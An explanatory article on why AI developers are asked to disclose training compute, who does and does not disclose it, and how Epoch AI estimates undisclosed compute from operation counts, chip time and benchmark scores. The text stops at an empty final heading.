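# Reporting the training compute of AI models

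## What training compute is and why researchers ask for it to be reported

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. The Perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, took about 7 × 10^5 FLOP to train, while GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10^25. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) give both figures in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, and ask everyone who trains a model to publish its training compute.

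### Amounts, speeds and stages

A model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run an example through the model, compare the output with the desired one, shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, each about a short word or part of a word. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Both stages use compute. More parameters mean more operations per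 token, and more tokens mean more repetitions, so training compute combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure.

The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second. It measures how fast a chip works, not the total work in a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), puts the peak speed of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilization. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Some older papers give the amount of compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or roughly 10^20 FLOP.

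Researchers care about total training compute because of scaling laws. Around 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and training compute grow. A laboratory can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and forecast how well a much larger one will predict text. An outsider who knows only a model's training compute can make a rougher forecast, which is why Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu describe compute as "among the best predictors of model performance". The curve applies to a particular training method, though, and a better method gives a lower error for the same compute.

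### From trend studies to a request

The effort to track training compute began at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of about 15 well-known systems, in 2018. They found that compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They chose compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas nobody has a good unit for new ideas or data quality. But they still had to reconstruct the figures. If a paper described the model fully, they counted its operations. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time, and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. They confirmed most of the results with the papers' authors, some of whom could not release the missing details.

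With so few data points, the trend depended heavily on which systems a researcher included. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. The same year, Lennart Heim updated the plot with 45 systems since 2012 and got a doubling time of 6.2 months. In that work, *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim also made an early request for reporting, urging researchers to share insights into their training runs by "disclosing the amount of compute used and its connected details". Heim wanted publication venues, ideally, to require this disclosure, and wanted someone to make recording the figure technically easier.

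*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then presented the largest of these early datasets, with 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months in the deep learning era. The paper also identified a separate group of very large corporate models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months from a much higher base. The group had only 16 to 19 models, depending on the analysis, and Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident that the distinction was real.

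Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000. Anyone who used the 2018 trend to forecast budgets or chip demand would have been badly wrong. The main remedy was more data, which was slow to collect. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the study by Epoch AI, the research institute that Sevilla leads, explains that authors often left out the hardware or the training time. The team then sometimes guessed the chip from the year of publication, and often assumed a utilization of 10%, less than a third of OpenAI's usual figure.

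*Please Report Your Compute* grew out of this experience. Heim commented on the paper but did not co-write it. Heim later worked on rules that use training compute, for instance in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024).

### Six reasons to publish the number

Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu first argue that reporting compute makes research easier to reproduce. They say journals and conferences already expect precise details of data and model design, and should expect the same for compute. A team that wants to repeat an experiment needs to know whether it has enough computing power. If a paper reports 10^22 FLOP, the team can work out that 64 H100s at 40% utilization would need about four and a half days. Without the figure, the team has to estimate the compute from the paper's other details or start training without knowing how long the run will take.

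Their next reason is comparison between models, and this is probably where a missing number does the most damage to the science. Take an invented case. Model A scores 60% on a test after training with 10^24 FLOP. A year later a different laboratory releases model B, which scores 72%. Researchers have trained A's design at several sizes and know that each tenfold increase in compute adds six points. How much of the 12-point gain comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute? The answer depends entirely on B's training compute:

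| Model B's training compute | Points from scale | Points from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 12 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 | 0 |

If the second laboratory withholds the figure, all three rows fit the evidence equally well, so one reader can credit the gain to good research and another to a large budget. With the figure, the split is still an estimate, since some methods help only at large scale, but others can check it. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu used a dataset of training compute estimates in this way to measure algorithmic progress in image classifiers.

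Reported compute also shows who can train large systems. A reader can multiply it by the price of chip time to estimate what a run cost, and judge whether universities or smaller countries could still afford a comparable one. The usual figure leaves out the failed runs and experiments that a newcomer would also have to pay for, so it understates the full cost. The authors also want researchers to name their compute providers, so that others can see who depends on whose machines.

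Reporting training compute would let outsiders study how performance changes with scale. They can get performance figures from public test results, but they also need to know how much compute was used to train each model. Laboratories can plot capability against compute using internal data, but the public rarely sees these plots. In late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss (the prediction error in pretraining) over time, Kaplan remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data".

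The next reason, forecasting, builds on that relation. If researchers know how performance rises with compute and how fast compute is growing, they can guess which abilities will appear and when, and warn safety researchers early. This is the most speculative of the six reasons. Scaling laws describe average prediction error, which falls smoothly as compute grows, while particular abilities can be absent in small models and present in larger ones. A compute figure can show that a new model used ten times as much compute as any earlier one, but not what the model will be able to do.

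The last reason to report compute is regulation. A model's capabilities and risks are hard to assess before training because nobody can test it yet, but its developer can state the planned compute in advance. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu suggest special review for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, an idea that lawmakers later took up as compute thresholds. Such a rule requires a consistent way to count operations.

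The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, makes a similar case by comparing compute reporting to financial accounting. Companies keep their books by shared rules, so investors can compare firms, but there is no accepted standard for compute. CSET adds two uses that are not among the six reasons: managing a company's own compute budget and working out the environmental impact of training.

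### What the authors want in the paper

The request is for researchers to state the total FLOP in the final training run of the model they report, along with the number format, which is the precision in which the chips store and multiply numbers. The format matters because it affects a chip's peak speed, which is typically twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Heim had made the same point in 2021, in the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, and had also warned that chips often perform a multiplication and an addition together, which some authors count as one operation and others as two. A paper that does not state its convention leaves the reader uncertain by a factor of two.

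Many papers give the type of chip and the training time instead. The authors reject this in a footnote: "Just reporting training time and hardware is not an acceptable substitute." A calculation shows why they are right. Suppose a paper reports 1,000 H100s running for 30 days. Erben and colleagues report that utilization in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, so with 16-bit numbers the run took between 5 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer might have used 8-bit numbers, the upper end doubles to about 3 × 10^24, which leaves a sixfold range. The developer could have narrowed it by also reporting the utilization and the number format.

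The paper's primary metric covers only the final training run, leaving out experiments and tuning (the trial runs in which developers choose settings). The paper acknowledges that including them "would be a more rigorous approach" but also more difficult. Epoch's 2022 dataset has the same limit because papers generally do not mention the compute used in discarded runs. Amodei and Hernandez also thought the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. That makes the final run the right figure for comparing models, though it is only a lower bound on the compute a developer must pay for to compete.

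### Is compute too hard to measure?

Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu acknowledge the most natural objection, that few standard tools exist for measuring compute and those are often unreliable. They learned this from a colleague's test, described in Hobbhahn (2021), *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?* The test ran 13 image classification networks on one type of Nvidia chip and recorded their operations with profilers, programs that log what a chip does. One profiling method counted a single operation 16 times in one network and recorded others as zero. Its count per image also changed with the number of images in a batch, which should make no difference.

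The same test supports the authors' reply that approximate methods are good enough. The problems came from the profiler. Counting the operations needed to run an example forward through a network was very simple, and several software packages gave the same answer. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so tripling the forward count estimates the total for a training step. Utilization rates calculated this way were often close to the measured ones once Hobbhahn removed the double counting. The results for two types of network remained implausible, probably because the profiler miscounted one kind of layer.

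The two methods also give similar estimates in other comparisons. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, OpenAI calculated 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from chip time. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. They stress that both are approximations, because software and chip settings affect the true count.

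Because training compute doubles every six months, an error of a factor of two shifts a model's place on the trend by half a year. That hardly matters on a chart that spans decades, but it matters a good deal for a developer just below a legal threshold. For applying such thresholds, agreed counting rules would help more than better measuring instruments, and the industry has begun to write some. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision.

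This objection is weakest for the companies whose figures people most want to see. An academic group may have to estimate its compute with Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide with an online calculator. A large developer pays for every hour of chip time and, as Erben and colleagues point out, keeps careful accounts of what it spends and how efficiently its chips run. Hannah Ritchie of the data site Our World in Data made the request again on this basis in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), arguing that AI companies already know how much compute they used to train their leading models and "could share it right away".

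## Who reports training compute and who does not

### Research papers

Academic authors have little commercial reason to hide their training compute, but in *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla and colleagues found that none of the 2021 prize-winning papers or honorable mentions at three leading AI conferences (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated it unambiguously. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute but generally did not enforce this strictly, and usually accepted a description of the hardware and training setup.

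NeurIPS has since asked for more in recent versions of the checklist that authors attach to their papers. Authors should state the type of processor, the memory and the running time, give the compute for each experiment, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the paper describes. The checklist does not prescribe a unit, so they can answer in hours of chip time. They can also answer "no" if they explain why.

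Surveys of what papers report are hard to compare. *Position*, a poster by Chiu that argues for routine carbon reporting, examined 1,000 papers from the ICML 2025 conference and found that 57.3% gave "compute metadata", up from 17% of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019. The poster does not define the term, and the comparison may be unfair. The 2019 figures match an earlier survey by Peter Henderson and colleagues, who found 17 papers with some measure of computational complexity, such as compute time or a count of operations, but 46 that named their hardware. If Chiu's 2025 count includes papers that only name their chips, the 2019 figure should be at least 46%, and most of the increase disappears. The poster also gives two different shares for papers that report carbon emissions, 1.8% and 5.9%. The 57.3% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of papers that state a FLOP total, which may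 be far lower.

Hao and colleagues found a much lower figure in 2025. Of 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, only 16.5% disclosed their use of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. This figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of AI Research*, a post by root on a peer review forum. According to the post, Hao and colleagues found no evidence that reporting compute hurt a paper's chances of acceptance, and attributed the gaps in reporting mostly to missing checklist requirements.

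If they are right, a firm rule should help, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, introduced one for 2026. Every author must submit a compute form that lists the type and number of GPUs, GPU and CPU use, total training time and FLOP, measures of efficiency, and the main results next to those of the strongest competing methods. Authors must report the minimum compute needed to reproduce the core results, but development logs and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributes) are optional. CVPR therefore requires roughly what Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu counted, which is the compute for the reported result and not for the whole project.

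CVPR's compute reporting form does not affect acceptance, and a separate committee reads it instead of the reviewers, which removes one reason to hide a large compute budget. But CVPR also gives efficiency awards based on compute per unit of performance gained, which reward authors who report low numbers. A third award, for detailed anonymized logs, should counteract this a little, since a log is harder to invent than a total.

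### Model releases

Conference rules usually do not apply to the largest models, because companies announce them in their own reports. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's total training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report did include a chart of loss against compute, which showed that scaling laws had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. But the chart set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed every other model's as a fraction of it, so readers could not tell how many operations any of the models had needed.

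Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1 gives the training compute of the largest version as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also gives the model's size, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of training data, 15.6 trillion tokens. Readers can use these figures to check the total, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published enough to work out the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for any one token, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the same multiplication gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, which have roughly the same peak speed as the H100.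 That implies a plausible utilization of about 34% of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, and utilization of the 8-bit peak was only half as high, so an outsider estimating compute from the chip hours alone could easily have been wrong by a factor of two.

| Model | What the developer published | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | FLOP total | 3.1 × 10^23 |
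| GPT-4 (2023) | Compute relative to smaller models | Outside estimate: up to 3 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | FLOP total, parameters, tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Active parameters, tokens, chip hours | About 3.3 × 10^24, derived |

Both examples of disclosure are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Releasing the weights probably makes a developer more willing to report compute, because it already reveals the parameter count and leaves only the number of tokens to hide. A developer that sells access to a closed model can keep both secret.

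The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on 100 indicators, suggests that openness has declined. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The companies and indicators changed between editions, which may explain part of the fall.

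In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The statement did not include a figure for any individual model.

### Why laboratories keep it secret

A rival can test a released model to see how capable it is. If the laboratory also reports the training compute, the rival can work out how much capability the laboratory gets from each operation, even though the figure doesn't reveal how the model was trained.

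If two laboratories have equally capable models and one learns that the other used a tenth of the compute, it knows that a method ten times as efficient exists. It can then move researchers from building larger clusters to looking for that method, with much less risk that the search will fail. The efficient laboratory funded the discovery and gets nothing in return.

Reporting training compute can also reveal a developer's strategy. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, so a rival that guesses a model's size from its speed and price can calculate how much data was used. If the developer reports pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, rivals also learn which stage it is prioritizing. In 2023, OpenAI hinted at a safety argument for withholding such information, which is that helping competitors catch up also speeds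 up the AI race and makes powerful models more widely available.

In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data that included training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

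Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that METR saw key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them. A rival could begin to reconstruct estimates of algorithmic progress from compute figures and public test scores. The redactions therefore support the companies' claim that training compute is sensitive, or at least show that Anthropic treats it as sensitive.

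METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, but outsiders would need Anthropic's compute figures to check this. The finding matters because it points to better methods and to AI doing more of the research. Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it, which is a reason to let more people examine it.

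### Ways to share less than everything

A developer could round its figure to the nearest half power of ten (10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and so on). The error would be at most a factor of about 1.8, which is no worse than the usual disagreement between the two ways of estimating compute and is accurate enough for a chart of trends. Rounding would hide a 30% advantage in efficiency from rivals, but not the tenfold advantage that a laboratory would most want to protect.

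Delaying disclosure protects developers more, because a rival gains little from knowing the exact compute of a model that its developer has already replaced twice. Researchers can still use figures for old models to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods. But nobody can use a delayed figure as a warning about the next model, so delayed reporting is much more useful for science than for regulation.

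For the newest models, that leaves confidential reporting to a regulator or auditor. METR's work at Anthropic was a partly successful trial of this arrangement. Outsiders saw the data, published their main conclusions and disclosed that redactions had affected the evidence. But METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic also controlled the access. According to Bot Mutiny, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, a risk that an auditor with a legal right to the figures would not face.

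None of these options fully addresses the secrecy argument. A laboratory that leads through efficiency loses more by reporting than one that leads through spending, even if everyone reports on the same day. But the argument concerns recent frontier models and does not explain why a company would withhold the figure for a three-year-old model.

### What laboratories publish instead

In 2026 the leading laboratories began to release other internal measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

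Allocation figures describe how a company divides its resources among activities, not how much compute it used to train a model. They can show whether the company is moving chips from serving customers to research, or from capabilities to safety. To turn a share into an amount, an outsider also needs the total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects the institute's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% share of that would be about $1 billion, but it would cover many experiments and models, so nobody could calculate the FLOP of a single training run from it.

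OpenAI went further on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki (2026) concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this.

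In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old pace, the drop from GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) would have taken six and a half years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from post-training.

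The measurement is open to some doubt because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of text from its own codebase and may not have corrected for a change in how its models cut text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

Even if the curve is accurate, it does not show whether the sudden improvement came from more compute, better data or a better method. Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help interpret it. Training compute for the same 13 models would be especially useful, because readers could compare each drop in loss with the drop that extra scale alone should have produced. Compute figures are therefore more useful when a loss curve has been published, since the scaling relation requires both.

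Anthropic released its own curve twelve days after OpenAI, and Kaplan described the release as "responding in kind". Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to do so a few days earlier. The exchange suggests that disclosure becomes easier once a competitor has gone first, which is encouraging for anyone who wants disclosure to become the norm.

In 机器之心's account, loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, so Anthropic may have built them on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones, and improved them afterwards. If so, adding up a full pretraining run for each would count the same compute three times. The curve also includes unreleased models. One from August 2026 already had a loss of 0.238, nearly equal to Fable 5.2's, and one from November reached 0.225.

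The score depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so these numbers don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that can't be compared between companies, because he thinks how the score changes within one family of models matters most. Comparing companies would require a common test, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build the dataset for one fairly easily.

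## How Epoch estimates compute that is not disclosed

Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,700 models, whose developers often don't disclose the training compute. *Estimation*, Epoch's documentation for its data on notable models, describes how it fills the gaps. If Epoch knows enough about a model's design and data, it counts the operations. Otherwise it estimates compute from the chips and the training time, usually by guessing the chips' utilization. When a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch can infer compute from the model's test scores, but this is the most speculative approach.

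### Counting operations

When a token passes forward through a language model, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much because, as Epoch AI explains in its guide, nearly every layer needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds how the layer's own parameters should change. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's input, which the layer before it needs for its own correction. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six:

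training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the data twice, every token counts twice. Updating the parameters takes further operations, but developers usually do this once for a large batch of examples, so Epoch ignores those operations.

The formula reproduces the total Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, but this is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy than it looks, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

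A better check is to add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch does this for the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models now follow, and gets 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token for the forward pass. Training used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9, or about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% too much. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables are usually too small a share to matter.

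For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward the estimate. Using all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24, which is 18 times too high and well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### Chips and training time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

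Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. The V100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is 2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI did not give the number format either. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company trained the model in 2020. For work before 2019, its guide recommends assuming 32-bit numbers, and for later academic work it suggests assuming the software's default settings. Epoch had asked a few PhD students how they optimized their training runs, and they typically answered that they just started the run and waited. A wrong guess can change the estimate considerably. MedBERT, a medical language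 model, trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers did not say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits, so its compute is uncertain by a factor of four.

Utilization is usually less of a problem. The guide lists published rates of 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a system that Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft researchers tuned for speed, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A guess of 40% would have been off by at most a factor of 1.6 for any of these. Epoch now considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs.

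DeepSeek-V3 shows how the two assumptions combine. From its 2.66 million chip-hours and a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, an outsider could have reached any of these totals:

| Assumed utilization | With the 16-bit peak | With the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |

The operation count was 3.3 × 10^24, so the estimates in the 16-bit column are close. Those in the 8-bit column are too high by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9, even though DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers. Knowing the format does not help much if the developer doesn't get the extra speed that 8-bit numbers allow.

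Sometimes Epoch AI has only the training cost to work from. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it combined the known cost with a cloud provider's rates and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Different assumptions about the total cost, hourly rate, utilization and numerical precision can produce a tenfold range. For example, $30 million at $3 an hour buys 10 million H100-hours, which at 30% utilization and 16-bit precision yields 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixty million dollars at $2 an hour, with 50% utilization and 8-bit precision, yields ten times as much.

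### Working back from benchmark scores

For many closed models, Epoch has only the scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. It collects the scores of models whose compute it knows and fits a curve for each benchmark. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, climbs, and levels off as scores approach the maximum. In its simplest form, the score *s* depends on *x*, the base-10 logarithm of training compute:

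s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here *m* is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the curve climbs. To estimate a model's compute from its score s, Epoch solves for x, which in this simple form gives x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median estimate.

Suppose an invented benchmark has *m* = 24 and *k* = 1.5. A score of 60% then implies 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and 65% implies 2.6 × 10^24. A score of 90% implies 2.9 × 10^25, and 95% implies 9.2 × 10^25. Five more points raise the estimate by about 40% in the middle of the curve but more than triple it near the top, so a test that the best models have nearly mastered is a poor guide to their compute.

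To check the method, Epoch left out models of known compute, refitted the curves without them, and compared the results with the real figures:

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run. However, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP.

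The method's main weakness is that its curve reflects how much performance the reference models got from each operation. If a developer gets the same scores from a quarter of the compute, the estimate will be four times too high. The largest error in the table is an example: the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch tries to limit this problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But it can test the method only on developers who publish enough to reveal their compute. If the secretive laboratories are also the most efficient, the average error of 2.2 understates the error for them.

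Newer models make this worse, because methods keep improving after the reference models come out. Epoch therefore did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering. Kaplan's data from December 2026 supports excluding reasoning models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. A curve fitted to ordinary language models would wrongly attribute all of o3's lead over GPT-4o to a larger conventional training run.

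Researchers also have to leave these estimates out of any study of how performance depends on compute, since the estimates are calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. In the earlier example, model B scores 12 points higher than model A, and A's design gains six points from each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers who imputed B's compute from A's curve would estimate it at 100 times A's and attribute the whole gain to scale, even if B's developer had used no more compute than A's and had better methods. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter out such entries.

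### Conventions and margins of error

Epoch's total for a model includes pretraining and the compute of any pretrained model it builds on. Epoch records fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, in a separate column. It identifies fine-tuning by the developer's description, or by whether a distinct phase of training clearly starts from a pretrained model. Separating the two made little difference when pretraining used nearly all the compute, but the main figure could now leave out a large reinforcement learning stage. Epoch counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations and doesn't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

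Each record also has a confidence label, which represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. If the hardware and training time are known and only the utilization is missing, the estimate is still Confident. MedBERT is only Likely because its number format is unknown. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than the label indicates.

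GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a Speculative record. Epoch pieced together the hardware and training time from secondhand reports and estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 34% utilization, 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would take about three months to do that much computation. A factor of 31 in each direction gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This range seems very cautious for the most closely studied model of its time. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch calls the same estimate "low-precision", a milder label than the "speculative" it gives other entries.

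Errors can also spread from one record to another. The start-up Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, just under the European threshold. Epoch recorded 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed the better model needed at least as much.

These margins matter most near a legal threshold. If Epoch records a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and marks it Likely, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, a range that includes both 10^25 and 10^26. Even a model marked Confident at 2 × 10^25 could be below the European threshold of 10^25. In its list, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out.

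### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

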